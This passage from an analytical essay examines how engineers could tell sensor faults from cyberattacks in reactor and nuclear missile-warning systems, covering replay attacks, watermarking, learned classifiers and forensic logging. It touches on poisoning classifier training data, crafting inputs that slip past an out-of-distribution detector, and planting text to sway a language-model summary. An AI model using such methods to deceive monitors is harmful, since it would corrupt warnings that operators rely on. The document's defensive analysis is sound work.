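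Network data and physical readings may also contradict each other. *Information Fusion Analysis of Cyber Attack Identification Based on D-S Evidence Theory* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2020) proposes handling this with a form of arithmetic that can leave part of the evidence undecided. The paper proposes it for identifying types of cyberattack, but it would work for faults too. Suppose the evidence gives a weight of 0.2 to a cyberattack, 0.1 to a fault and 0.7 to "one or the other". The support for a cyberattack then lies between 0.2 and 0.9. This range would show an operator that the cause was still open, which a single figure at the midpoint, 0.55, would hide.

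### Comparing two copies of one reading

Statistical change detection can work without network data. Many plants send a sensor's reading down two channels, and when each channel goes wrong helps to locate the problem. Wang, Di Maio and Zio, in *A Non-Parametric Cumulative Sum Approach for Online Diagnostics of Cyber Attacks*, tested this on a computer model of ALFRED, a European design for a lead-cooled reactor.

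They followed one coolant temperature, which should stay at 400 °C. The plant copies the sensor's reading to a control channel, which adjusts the water flow, and to a monitoring channel. A program keeps a running score for each channel. For a rise in temperature, the rule is:

new score = old score + reading − 401.005, or zero if the result is negative

In normal operation, the score keeps falling back towards zero. If the readings rose to 402 °C and stayed there, the score would rise by 0.995 each time and pass the alarm level of 4.0 on the fifth reading. The method can therefore detect a small, lasting shift even when no single reading looks unusual. The team chose 4.0 because the score never exceeded 3.6 in 100 simulated runs of normal operation.

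A sensor fault corrupts the reading before the plant copies it to the control and monitoring channels, so both raise the alarm almost together. The simulated intruder altered only the control channel, which usually raised the alarm first. The controller then reacted to the false temperature and changed the real one, so the monitoring channel raised its alarm later or not at all. In 100 reference runs, the two alarms came 0 to 3 seconds apart after a fault and 12 to 501 seconds apart after a cyberattack. The team therefore classified an event as a cyberattack if the gap was longer than 10 seconds.

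The main test had 800 runs, half with faults and half with cyberattacks. The faulty sensors read too high or too low, drifted, became noisy or froze, and the intruder imitated each of these failures. In 3.1% of runs an alarm went off before the fault or attack began, and in 2.5% no alarm went off. The lowest misclassification rate was 2.9%, with a cut-off of 8 or 9 seconds. Since that figure includes the missed events, faults and cyberattacks were confused in only about three of the 800 runs. The classification would be available about ten seconds after the first alarm.

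The false alarms would be a nuisance in continuous use. Each event began at a random point in a 1,000-second run, so an average of 500 seconds of normal operation came before it. Twenty-five false alarms in 800 such periods is about one every four and a half hours for a single sensor.

A bigger problem is that every simulated fault occurred before the plant copied the reading, and every cyberattack occurred afterwards. The ten-second rule therefore shows where an error entered, which indicates whether it was deliberate only because of how the simulation was designed. Under the rule, a break in the electronics feeding one channel would count as a cyberattack, and data that an intruder altered before the copying would count as a sensor fault.

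This rule would probably have misclassified the false alarm of June 1980. The false missiles appeared on SAC's screens but not NORAD's, so the rule would have indicated a cyberattack, when the most likely cause was a failed chip.

### Newer tests on recorded data

Recent studies use data from real equipment, though the cyberattacks are still artificial. In *A Comprehensive AI-Driven Cybersecurity Framework for Advanced Nuclear Reactor Control Systems*, Blakely, Li and colleagues (2025) used recordings from a test loop at Argonne National Laboratory that circulates molten sodium, as some reactors do, but has no nuclear core. They altered the recordings to imitate 12 kinds of cyberattack at five levels of severity, then compared four detectors in 243 experiments.

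A detector that looks for changes in each sensor's statistics did best, with an average AUC of 0.785. AUC is the chance that a detector gives a higher score to a random moment during a cyberattack than to a random normal moment, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The other three detectors, which relied on neural networks or relationships between sensors, averaged between 0.58 and 0.64. More severe cyberattacks were mostly no easier to detect.

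One cyberattack exploited the best detector's reliance on tiny natural variations in the readings. It removed those variations by rounding, so that 23.47291 °C became 23.5 °C, and added random noise. In some experiments, the genuine data looked more suspicious than the falsified data.

All these scores come from comparing cyberattacks with normal operation, not with broken equipment. Blakely and colleagues acknowledge that faults and cyberattacks remain hard to tell apart because both can violate expected physical relationships. They evaluated a tool that checks readings against physical laws, such as conservation of mass and energy. It treats slow changes that spread consistently through related sensors as signs of wear, and abrupt, inconsistent changes as possible signs of tampering. This distinction seems reasonable for pipes and pumps, but a computer chip can also fail abruptly and produce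 inconsistent numbers.

In *A One-Class Explainable AI Framework for Identification of Non-Stationary Concurrent False Data*, Dahm, Theos and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on records of normal operation from Purdue University's small research reactor. The network predicts what the neutron count, which indicates the reactor's power, will be in five seconds. The system raises an alarm when the network's average error over the last 5 or 60 seconds is too large. To test it, they spliced 70 seconds of data from real shutdowns into records of the reactor at high power, as an intruder might do to convince operators that the reactor was off.

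The program correctly labelled about 93% of the seconds in the falsified records. It caught about 81% of the seconds that contained false data, but mostly missed the first few, before the false shutdown began. In normal operation, including real emergency shutdowns, it wrongly flagged less than 1% of seconds.

The program then applies further rules to find the cause. For example, if a control rod's reported position jumps twice in a row while the rod is not moving, the program attributes the jumps to injected false data and rules out equipment failure. That conclusion is too strong, because a broken position sensor could produce the same jumps. The team did not test the program on broken sensors and suggested drifting sensors as future work.

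### Hiding a secret signal in the system

Replay attacks are especially hard to detect by monitoring alone. *DynaMark* (2025), a study of machine-tool controllers, explains that an intruder can replay a recording made under the same operating conditions, so that the differences between expected and received readings have the same statistics as in normal operation.

According to Dahm and colleagues, Mo and Sinopoli proved in 2009 that a standard failure detector could miss an attack that replays recorded readings, and proposed a remedy. The controller adds small random changes, called a watermark, to its commands and keeps them secret. Live readings respond to the current changes, so a recording can be detected because it shows the response to old ones.

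Suppose, with invented numbers, that a controller tosses a coin every second and turns a heater slightly up or down. Each move shifts the next temperature reading by 0.1 °C in the same direction. A program takes each reading's difference from the recent average, reverses its sign if the heater moved down, and adds up the results. Without any noise, four seconds might look like this:

| | Second 1 | Second 2 | Second 3 | Second 4 | Sum |
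|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current secret move | up | down | down | up | |
| Live reading | +0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | +0.1 | |
| Live reading after sign reversal | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 | 0.4 |
| Replayed reading | +0.1 | +0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | |
| Replayed reading after sign reversal | +0.1 | −0.1 | +0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |

If the readings also contain random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 °C, twice the size of the signal, live data give a sum of about 10 over 100 seconds, with a standard deviation of 2. Replayed data give about 0, with a standard deviation of 2.2. If the program raises an alarm whenever the sum is below 5, it will reject live data 0.6% of the time and miss a replay 1.3% of the time.

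After 25 seconds, with the alarm level again halfway between the two averages, these error rates would be 11% and 13%. Doubling the heater moves would reduce them to 0.6% and 4% but disturb the plant more. *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) describes this disturbance as an unavoidable drawback of watermarking the control input, and mentions schemes that reduce it, such as adding the watermark only periodically.

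Engineers have applied the idea to much more than simulated heaters. Ahmed et al. (2022), in *A practical physical watermarking approach to detect replay attacks*, tested it on a real water distribution system. *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (2026) applies it to robots that steer by camera, where the intruder replays old images. The robot's secret movements should be visible in the camera's images.

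A watermark can also help to separate a replay attack from a fault. Zhao and Smidts (2020), in *A control-theoretic approach to detecting and distinguishing replay attacks from other anomalies*, extended Mo and Sinopoli's method with a second statistical test for this purpose. They worked with a simplified mathematical model of a nuclear plant and synthetic data. In the heater example, a simpler way to separate the two is to keep a record of past moves:

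| Condition | Matches the current moves? | Matches some past moves? | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy sensor | Yes | No | None |
| Sensor reads 3 °C too high | Yes | No | Average is 3 °C too high |
| Frozen sensor | No | No | Readings never vary |
| Replay attack | No | Yes | None |

Finding the old recording takes longer than rejecting the data as live. A recording from the previous day could begin at any of 86,400 seconds. With 100 seconds of data and the same pass mark of 5, about 1,100 of those starting points would match by chance. With 400 seconds of data and a pass mark of 25, the chance of even one false match falls to about one in a thousand. Operators could therefore learn in under two minutes that the data were probably not live, but would need almost seven minutes to show that the data came from a recording.

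*Revisiting a Watermark Based Detection Scheme to Handle Cyber Physical Attacks* shows that the original watermark scheme catches intruders who only eavesdrop, but not those who also work out a model of the plant. Someone who can read the commands and knows how the heater affects the temperature could calculate the expected temperature change and add it to the false data. The paper proposes using several watermarks to catch both kinds of intruder.

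### What carries over to missile warning

A warning system produces plenty of normal data, so engineers could train a detector like the one at Purdue to flag unusual readings. Training a classifier to identify the cause would be much harder, because the public record contains no confirmed case of spoofing to train it on. Wang and colleagues needed 100 labelled runs just to choose their ten-second cut-off. Engineers at NORAD would have to invent the intrusions for their training data, and might build in an assumption as misleading as the one about where faults occur.

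Even a fairly accurate classifier could cause trouble if real spoofing is rare. At NORAD's old rate of about 98 possible threats a year, a classifier that misclassified 3% of faults and natural triggers as spoofing would produce about three false reports of enemy interference a year, possibly during a crisis.

An intruder can also adapt to the defences. Li and colleagues warn that someone inside a network can quietly watch it and learn its main patterns, as the defenders do. They therefore monitor fainter patterns that depend on the details of the defenders' own model. They accept that this may fail against an insider who has the same model, and recommend combining it with active probing. An intruder in a warning system might also imitate a known malfunction. Random 2s in the missile counts would remind engineers of the 1980 chip failure, and a classifier trained on past faults would probably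 label them a malfunction.

Active probing is harder with infrared satellites because they only receive. A plant operator can adjust a heater and check the thermometer, but NORAD cannot adjust a Russian missile to see whether its plume responds. It could still probe the equipment it controls, for example by turning a satellite slightly at secret times. The whole scene should then shift in the satellite's picture, as it does for the robot's camera. But repositioning a sensor can itself cause odd readings, so frequent moves could create more of the doubtful data they were meant to resolve. Radars are easier to probe because they transmit their own pulses. Engineers could vary the pulses in secret and check that the echoes vary too.

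Another option is to watermark the sensor's output. A second article by Zhang, Keliris and colleagues (2021) discusses a scheme by Ferrari and Teixeira that does this without disturbing the plant. Put simply, the sensor multiplies its readings by a changing secret factor, and the receiver reverses this. If someone inserted an old recording into the link, the receiver would apply the wrong factor and get distorted readings. For a satellite, this would protect the link to the ground. It would not help against a false light source aimed at the sensor, or against an intruder in the computers that handle the data after the receiver removes the watermark.

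Speed may be less of an obstacle than the lack of examples. The reactor tests needed between about ten seconds and a minute, and the heater example needed 100 seconds, all less than the four minutes Blair allowed for the first report of confidence in a warning. But the methods work on long, continuous streams of readings, and a false warning may be as brief as the six-second display of 28 May 1980.

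### Test sources and real launches

Engineers can make up for some of these weaknesses by showing a satellite something they control. The laser tests of Vela 6911 are an early example. Suppose a secret coin toss decided every ten seconds whether a light on the ground flashed or stayed dark. A recording would match ten tosses in a row by chance only once in 1,024 times, so ground staff could be fairly sure within 100 seconds whether the picture was live.

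This would work better against an intruder who wants to hide a launch than against one who wants to cause a false alarm. Replaying a quiet period to hide a launch removes the current flashes, but an intruder could cause a false alarm by adding missiles to the live picture, where the flashes would still be present.

A test source also checks only what it imitates, which was the weakness of Vela's short laser pulses.

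Secrecy also conflicts with safe testing. Advance notice helped officers recognise stray test data in March 1980, but an insider with the same notice would know when to let the live picture through. Engineers could avoid alarming watch officers by keeping the source too faint to trigger a missile report, but then the test would not show whether the system reports missiles correctly.

Real launches test the satellites, radars and computers together. At the Soviet rate of 50 to 60 test launches a year, a system that missed one launch in twenty would have only about a 6% chance of detecting every launch in a year, so a year without a miss would be fairly good evidence that the system was working. When intelligence agencies know of a launch in advance and the system fails to report it, engineers have a clear case to investigate. But these launches came only about once a week, so a new fault could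 go unnoticed for days. They also provide no examples of spoofing unless an intruder interferes with a test.

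## Do learned systems make errors harder to attribute?

Engineers specified how the chips and programs behind the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 should behave. A learned system gets its behaviour from training on data, so nobody has written down the rule by which it labels a particular scene "missile". Governments have begun to take positions on such software in nuclear command, but they have mostly addressed who decides to fire and have said much less about how to trace errors.

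### What governments have said

In December 2025, the UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on AI in nuclear command systems, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*. The resolution demands human control and oversight of these systems for as long as nuclear weapons exist. It lists "malfunction, exploitation or intrusion" among the technical limits of AI, but it mainly asks states for policies that keep people in control and does not call for records or inquiries that could be used to tell a fault from an intrusion.

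The United States and Russia opposed the UN resolution. The General Assembly's disarmament committee had approved it in November by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

China and the United States had affirmed a year earlier that they would "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". France and the United Kingdom promise human control of "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions", which seems to cover software that classifies launches, because warnings inform the decision. The Chinese and American commitment covers only the decision itself, so a learned classifier could produce every warning a president receives without violating it.

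The US Congress has endorsed AI in warning, within limits. It wrote in the defence act for 2025 that machine learning could strengthen the security of early warning networks (AGORA, *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*). The same section makes it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the need for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The Senate's draft of the next year's act would have sped up an AI platform that fuses data for early warning, but the final law left this out (GovWin IQ, *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?*).

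A proposal from the House Armed Services Committee is more relevant to attribution. MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup* reports that the committee's June 2026 defence bill would set up a programme to identify, track, analyse and fix AI problems across the Defense Department. It was still a committee bill at that point, and it was unclear whether the programme would cover classified warning software.

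### What is in use, in development and on order

Public documents do not show whether a learned system now helps decide what an American warning officer sees. Even less is public about Russian and Chinese warning software. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), an article for a Washington arms-control group, describes today's US systems as semi-automated, with software detecting and tracking possible launches and people interpreting the results.

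*Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, by the American defence analysts Scharre and Depp (2026), describes nuclear uses of AI as "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, but it does mention AI in the cybersecurity of nuclear command systems. Security software would be one of the few sources of evidence on whether someone had tampered with warning data. If it made a mistake, investigators could blame an intruder for a fault, or mistake an intrusion for a fault.

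Northrop Grumman's software is a clearer example of a learned system for missile warning. According to Agahi, the company was developing a machine-learning program for the US Space Force in 2024 that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to classify it as a missile or not. The program was meant to reduce false missile tracks, but it is unclear whether it does so or whether the Space Force has used it.

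In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, requested bids for software that would fuse satellite imagery, live video, radar data and classified intelligence reports into one picture of space and missile threats. The request, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, has a deadline of 24 September and is not specific to nuclear warning. Results should appear within five seconds of the data arriving, and preferably within two. Bidders must also provide "transparent reasoning, confidence scoring, and data provenance" (provenance is a record of where each item came from). Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) reported that the alerts could go to an analyst or drive automated workflows.

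The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* makes the stronger claim that the US military is increasingly building AI into the systems that predict nuclear launches. It cites government documents, contracting records and commanders' statements. The article is mainly about intelligence gathered before a launch, but such predictions could still affect a warning. Blair described NORAD as needing two positive signs for high confidence and accepting intelligence as one of them. If NORAD still follows that rule, one wrong prediction and one false satellite alarm would be enough for high confidence.

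### Four ways to get the same wrong answer

Suppose a satellite system passes short infrared recordings to a learned classifier, which reduces each recording to two numbers. The first, b, is brightness, where 1 is a typical missile plume. The second, m, runs from 0 for a motionless spot to 1 for one that moves as a missile does. Real classifiers use many more features, and training usually determines what they are, but two are enough to show the problem. Training has produced this rule:

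score = 5b + 4m − 5

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

A typical missile has b = 1 and m = 1, so it scores 4 and gets a confidence of 98.2%. The system alerts officers when the confidence exceeds 80%.

One night the classifier reports a missile at 98.2%, and there is no missile. At least four things could have gone wrong:

| Cause | What happened | b | m | Score | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
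| Unfamiliar natural scene | Clouds reflected the sun one after another, at an angle missing from the training data | 1 | 1 | 5 + 4 − 5 = 4 | 98.2% |
| Failing sensor | Neighbouring detector elements stuck at a high value one after another | 1 | 1 | 5 + 4 − 5 = 4 | 98.2% |
| Flaw in training | Someone had labelled gas flares as missiles, so training produced 9b instead of 5b, and a motionless flare came into view | 1 | 0 | 9 + 0 − 5 = 4 | 98.2% |
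| Crafted input | Someone altered the data so that the classifier would report a missile | 1 | 1 | 5 + 4 − 5 = 4 | 98.2% |

The clouds are a natural trigger, the stuck detector and the mislabelled flares are malfunctions, and the altered data are spoofing. The confidence is the same in each case because the formula uses only b and m, and neither contains information about the cause. A recording of ten frames, each 100 by 100 pixels, holds 100,000 brightness values. The classifier reduces them to a single number, and nobody can recover the values or identify what produced them from that number.

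Whoever mislabelled the flares in the training data may have done so by accident or on purpose. Klare reports that many experts, including former military officials, fear the "poisoning" of nuclear decision-making systems with false or corrupted data. Investigators who traced the error to a batch of bad labels would still have to find out who supplied the batch and why.

The 98.2% figure can be read as the chance that a missile is present only if the scenes in service resemble the training data and include the same share of missiles. Suppose a classifier detects 98% of missiles and misclassifies 2% of harmless scenes as missiles. On a test set with equal numbers of missile and harmless scenes, 98% of its missile reports will be correct. If only one scene in a thousand contains a missile, fewer than 5% of them will be correct.

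Strange inputs can even push the confidence up. A motionless patch of sunlit cloud, twice as bright as a typical plume, has b = 2 and m = 0. It scores 5 and gets 99.3%, more than the typical missile. The classifier can only choose between "missile" and "no missile", and has no output for a scene unlike anything in its training data. Large neural networks do not follow such a simple formula, but they too can give very confident answers far from their training data. (The Soviet computer's "highest" reliability rating in 1983 shows that hand-written software can have a similar weakness.)

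### Why errors may become harder to trace

In 1980 investigators at least had a suspect chip to send to laboratories. A classifier may have no such part. Suppose engineers blame the sunlit-cloud error on the weight for brightness, the 5 in the formula, and cut it to 3:

| Scene | Confidence with 5b | Confidence with 3b |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlit cloud (b = 2, m = 0) | 99.3% | 73% |
| Typical missile (b = 1, m = 1) | 98.2% | 88% |
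| Dim missile (b = 0.6, m = 1) | 88% | 69% |

The false alarm falls below the 80% alert level, but so does the dim missile. The weight of 5 was a compromise among all the examples in the training data, not a fault like a broken chip. In a large network, that compromise is spread over millions of weights.

A classifier can also hide the kind of clue that helped officers in June 1980, when they rejected the warning partly because the numbers made no sense. Given similar nonsense, a classifier would still produce a neat answer such as "missile, 98%", and officers would need to see the raw data to notice anything odd.

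Fusing sensor data makes errors even harder to attribute. Suppose a program starts from even odds and treats a satellite and a radar as independent. If the satellite data alone imply a 99% chance of a missile and the radar data alone imply 20%, the odds of 99 to 1 and 1 to 4 multiply to about 25 to 1, or 96%. If each sensor alone implies 83%, or about 4.9 to 1, the combined odds are about 24 to 1, which is also 96%. An officer who sees only the final figure would not know that the radar had found little to support the warning in the first case.

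A learned fusion model may use only one of its sensors. If the training data contain only real launches and quiet periods, the satellite and the radar will nearly always agree. A model that relies on the satellite alone would score about as well as one that needs both, so training would not strongly favor either. The difference would appear only when sunlight on cloud triggered the satellite and the radar detected nothing. Officers might believe for years that they had dual phenomenology when the model was using only one sensor.

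Updates can also make errors harder to attribute. The Defense Innovation Unit wants software that updates its models of weapons performance in real time, and it counts continuous monitoring and retraining in a bidder's favour. Suppose an update cuts the brightness weight from 5 to 3 the day after the sunlit-cloud alarm. To reproduce the alarm, investigators need the version that was running that night. If they run the recording through the new version, they will get 73% and no alert. If they don't know about the update, they may then wrongly conclude that a computer fault caused the alarm, or that someone altered the recording.

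### Why errors may become easier to trace

Investigators can copy software, so they could reproduce a classifier's false alarm within hours if they had its unchanged weights and a recording of its input. This would give them a great advantage over the board that investigated NORAD's November 1979 failure and could not reproduce it.

A replay narrows down the cause. If it gives 98.2% again, the computer almost certainly ran the model correctly, and the cause lies in the model or in the data that reached it. If it gives 3%, either the hardware erred that night or the model or the recording has changed since. A replay could therefore distinguish a temporary chip failure in the classifier's own computer from the four causes in the table, but not those four from one another.

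To find out what triggered the warning, the team would have to vary the input, for example by blanking out one patch of the picture at a time to see which patches the warning depends on. If one run takes a hundredth of a second, 10,000 runs take 100 seconds. If the warning disappears only when they blank out one row of detector elements, and the same row misbehaves in recordings from other nights, a failing sensor is the likely cause. If the warning depends on a bank of cloud that a weather satellite also recorded, a natural trigger is more likely.

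The team could check for a training flaw by retraining the classifier without the suspect labels. Training usually involves some randomness, so one new version would prove little. Suppose the error appears in all of ten versions trained with the labels and in none of ten trained without them. If the labels made no difference, ten errors among twenty versions would fall this way by chance only about once in 185,000 times. NORAD's engineers had no comparable experiment, because the 1980 fault had appeared on only three days.

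Errors caused by crafted inputs are harder to attribute. Replaying the data can show which part caused the warning, but not how that part got there. Investigators would need evidence from outside the model, such as a copy of the data saved before anyone could have altered it.

Learned systems might also help detect faults in other equipment. Agahi suggests that AI could search sensor readings for unusual patterns that indicate a malfunction, or compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles. Both seem useful, but operators can recognise that data is false without locating the fault that produced it. NORAD's officers recognised the false data of 28 May 1980 immediately, but the fault was still there six days later.

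### When a replay can be trusted

All of this depends on repeatable computation, meaning that the same input to the same model always gives the same output. Ordinary computer arithmetic does not guarantee this, because computers round their results and the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant figures and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Going from left to right, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds up to 101. The processors that run large models split long sums between many small units, and may combine the parts in a different order on each run.

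Real machines keep more digits, so the differences in a narrow classifier are usually tiny and matter only when the confidence is very close to the alert level. Engineers can also force a fixed order of addition, though this usually slows the computation.

To replay the classifier's decision, the team also needs the same weights, program and data-cleaning steps. If the classifier compares each frame with earlier ones, they need those frames too, because otherwise the replay starts in a different state. If any part of the system uses random numbers, they need to reproduce those as well.

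Investigators can check repeatability by running one recording through the system a thousand times. If something makes the result differ in one run out of a hundred, the chance of a thousand identical results is about 0.004%. The test should run on the original type of machine under a realistic load, because a lightly loaded laboratory computer might not reproduce the conditions of a busy night at the warning centre.

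### Unfamiliar or crafted?

One possible safeguard is a second program that flags inputs unlike the training data. In the 2025 reactor experiments, one such program, the Purdue network, caught most of the false data with few false alarms, but most of the detectors tried on Argonne's recordings did little better than guessing.

A warning centre would need to make a harder distinction, between a previously unrecorded natural event and a deliberately crafted input. Both differ from normal data, so a detector might flag both.

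Suppose a detector flags 1% of ordinary scenes, 90% of unfamiliar natural scenes and 90% of crafted inputs. Suppose also that, among false missile reports, unfamiliar scenes are 50 times as common as crafted inputs. A flag is good evidence that the scene is out of the ordinary, but the odds stay at 50 to 1 in favor of an unfamiliar scene over a crafted input, because the detector flags both equally often.

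If the deceiver knows about the detector, the absence of a flag can make a crafted input more likely, and an officer who took it as a sign of sound data would be mistaken. Suppose the deceiver keeps crafted inputs so close to the training data that the detector flags only 20% of them. A flag then raises the odds in favour of a natural scene from 50 to 1 to 225 to 1. Without a flag, the odds fall to about 6 to 1, and the chance of a crafted input rises from 2% to 14%.

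The false data at Purdue were of this kind, since each reading was genuine and only its place in the record was wrong. A program that checked each reading separately would have found nothing unusual.

Evidence from outside the classifier is more useful for telling a real reflection from a crafted input. Another satellite should also record a real cloud, even if the glare isn't visible from its angle. The reflection should return when the sun and the first satellite are next in the same positions and the clouds are similar. A crafted input may appear in only one link or computer and never return. But this comparison requires other recordings and perhaps months of waiting.

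### Fewer alarms, harder cases

Analysts of nuclear risk disagree about whether AI belongs in warning systems. Agahi thinks it could help operators rule out false alarms and recognise faulty sensors, but may lack the political and military context needed to judge whether a launch is a real threat. Agahi's example of what can go wrong is a strike in a conventional war, which hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Agahi presents it as a case of relying on AI-generated assessments without properly checking the intelligence behind them. To attribute such an error, investigators would have to distinguish between bad intelligence, a bad model and a human failure to check.

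Dnes.bg's *Как фалшивите видеоклипове могат да доведат до края на света?* summarises, in Bulgarian, an essay by Erin Dumbacher in Foreign Affairs. Dumbacher argues that people should keep control of early warning until engineers can prevent both the faking of data and hallucination, in which a language model produces false statements. Dumbacher warns, for example, that an AI-supported intelligence platform could raise a false alarm about an enemy's mobilisation or even a dirty-bomb attack.

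Part of the disagreement arises because Agahi hopes mostly for fewer false alarms, while the difficulties of attribution concern how well anyone can explain each one. At NORAD's old rate of 98 possible threats a year, there would be about ten unexplained cases if one in ten stayed unexplained. If a classifier filtered out nine-tenths of the alarms, but half of the remainder stayed unexplained, there would be about five. There would be fewer unexplained alarms in total, even though each alarm would be harder to explain on average.

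The filter would probably be an improvement, but a smaller one than expected from the numbers. The alarms that got through would be the ones that looked most like missiles, so officers would find them harder to dismiss. The officers would also have had less practice.

### Classifiers, fusion models and language models

A narrow classifier for infrared recordings is the easiest kind of learned system to investigate. It can be small, and engineers can freeze it, reproduce its outputs and test it on thousands of altered inputs. They would have a good chance of recognising when a failing sensor or a flaw in training had caused an error. To identify an unfamiliar natural scene as the cause, they would often need supporting data from elsewhere, and for a crafted input they nearly always would. The claim that learning makes errors untraceable is therefore too strong for this kind of system. In some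 respects, a frozen classifier would be easier to examine than NORAD's equipment was in 1980.

Fusion models are harder to replay faithfully, because engineers need every input in its original order and with its original delays. At the Defense Innovation Unit's normal rate of 20 to 30 megabytes a minute, a full year of data comes to between 10 and 16 terabytes, which would fit on a few hard drives, so storage should not be the main obstacle. The bigger risk is that the system saves the fused score without recording which sensor disagreed. The unit's demand for data provenance would help if the final system meets it. Engineers would also have to test whether the model uses each sensor, for example by removing the radar data from old recordings and checking that the model's confidence falls.

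A language model that summarises reports for a duty officer may invent a launch, accurately repeat a false report of one, or leave out the report that contradicts the others. Someone might also have planted text in a report to influence the summary. Many language models choose each word partly at random, and each word affects the ones that follow, so a replay may produce a different summary. Investigators would have to run many replays and count how often the false sentence appears. If it appears in three of a thousand, chance is a plausible explanation, and even if it never appears, it could still occur up to about 0.3% of the time.

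But an officer can compare a software-written summary with the reports it came from. If the summary mentions twelve missiles and none of the reports do, the officer can reject that sentence within a minute or so, even if engineers never find out why the software wrote it.

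## What would a forensic log have to record?

Replays and tests require records of what the equipment received and did, but investigators of the 1979 to 1983 alarms often had poor ones. NORAD kept no records of false data from its own computers before June 1980, so nobody could check whether stray 2s had appeared earlier. Its staff could not see the messages they were sending to SAC. The board that examined the November 1979 alarm could not reproduce the failure, and in 1983 Petrov did not fill in his logbook.

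A log without these gaps would run all the time, copy outgoing as well as incoming messages, and save enough of the system's state for engineers to rerun it. It would not depend on a busy officer finding time to write.

NORAD's chronology, *3/6 June False Indications*, lists "data recordings analyzed" among the steps after 3 June but does not describe what was on them. The recordings evidently did not settle the matter, because NORAD then reran its system.

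### Eight things to save

| Record | Contents | Explanations it helps to separate |
|---|---|---|
| Raw sensor data | Brightness values or radar echoes before any filtering | A real light or object; an error in later processing |
| Synchronised time | One time standard for every entry, with each clock's known error | An error that spread from NORAD; one that began at a command post |
| Messages | A numbered copy at the entry and exit of each processor | An error made inside the processor; one that arrived from outside |
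| Live-or-test mark | A label that the source of the data attaches | Stray test data; spoofing |
| Software and model versions | A code identifying each program and each set of model weights | A flaw in approved software; an unapproved change |
| Settings | Switch positions, thresholds, wiring, the channel in use, supply voltages | A broken part; a sound part that someone set up wrongly |
| Model outputs | The score and confidence for each sensor, before and after fusion | A misclassified reading; a mistake in combining good readings |
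| Operators' screens and actions | Screen images, keystrokes, orders and calls | A false display; a correct display that someone misread |

The documents on the June 1980 alarms show how hard it can be to reconcile recorded times. NORAD's chronology starts the 3 June alarm at 05:25 and the 6 June alarm at 19:49. Hart and Goldwater put them at about 2:26 a.m. and 3:38 p.m., Washington time. The differences are about three hours for the first alarm and more than four for the second, so a single time-zone difference cannot explain both. Even if the chronology used a different time zone for each day, eleven minutes of the second difference would remain unexplained.

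Two timestamps show which event came first only if they are further apart than the possible errors of both clocks added together. If each clock could be wrong by three seconds, an event stamped five seconds after another might have happened before it. Clock errors could also produce wrong results in an automatic test such as Wang and colleagues' ten-second rule for telling faults from cyberattacks. If one channel's clock had been fifteen seconds out, the rule would have labelled every simulated sensor fault a cyberattack. Many systems take their time from navigation satellites, whose signals an enemy can spoof, so the log should also record the time from a local clock and any difference between it and satellite time.

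On 3 June, according to NORAD's chronology, the Pentagon's display showed "non-threat missiles" four minutes before SAC's first false display. These could have been real missiles on a harmless course or an early sign of the fault, and copies of the messages might have shown which.

A mark showing whether data is live or test has to survive every later processing step. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, NORAD convened a conference on 5 March 1980, about a minute after a simulation tape had started, because a computer had matched a simulated target to a real one. A mark on the simulated target alone could have disappeared when the computer merged the two. Anything built partly from test data should therefore carry the mark too. Officers should still see the marked data, because if their screens hid everything labelled "test", an intruder could hide a real attack by labelling it that way.

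Settings include hardware conditions, such as supply voltage, that a programmer would not normally check. Hart and Goldwater report that after the June alarms, the Air Force's communications command checked more than 3,000 wires in over 400 circuits and corrected errors in the wiring and its documentation. Other engineers worked on the 5-volt and 12-volt power supplies in part of the communications equipment and rewired the power distribution. The senators did not link this work to the false alarms. But an unsteady power supply can make a good chip malfunction, and the chip will then work normally in laboratory tests. A record of the voltages would have let investigators test this explanation when a chip would not fail again.

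The operators' part of the log matters because people can spread an error without a computer. During the threat assessment conference of 3 June, the Atlantic Command wrongly reported signs of submarine-launched missiles. NORAD's chronology does not record why. The command's screen may have shown a false count, or an officer may have repeated something he heard on the line.

Accounts also differ on how far the alert went. According to the National Security Archive, the New York Times reported that missile crews had gone to a higher state of alert and that submarine crews had been notified, but the Pentagon's fact sheet mentioned neither. A timed record of orders would show whether the newspaper was wrong or the fact sheet was incomplete.

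### A 000 that becomes 002

Suppose a log had kept four copies of one line-check message on the night of 3 June, which we can call message 5017.

| Point in the chain | Time | Missile count |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the warning computer | 02:25:10.0 | 000 |
| Entering the multiplexer | 02:25:10.1 | 000 |
| Leaving the multiplexer | 02:25:10.2 | 002 |
| Arriving at SAC | 02:25:10.4 | 002 |

The count changed inside the multiplexer, so the sensors, the warning computer, the line and SAC's screen did not introduce this error. The copy at SAC confirms that the multiplexer sent 002, so the recorder at its exit was not at fault. Engineers need the message number because line checks followed one another continuously, and without it they might compare two different messages.

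The four copies do not show why the count changed. A failing chip, a programming error or an intruder in the multiplexer could each turn 000 into 002. The copies also do not prove that no missiles were in the air, because 000 is only what the warning computer reported. If the satellites had missed two missiles, or someone had altered the data to hide them before it reached the multiplexer, 002 would have been the right number by accident.

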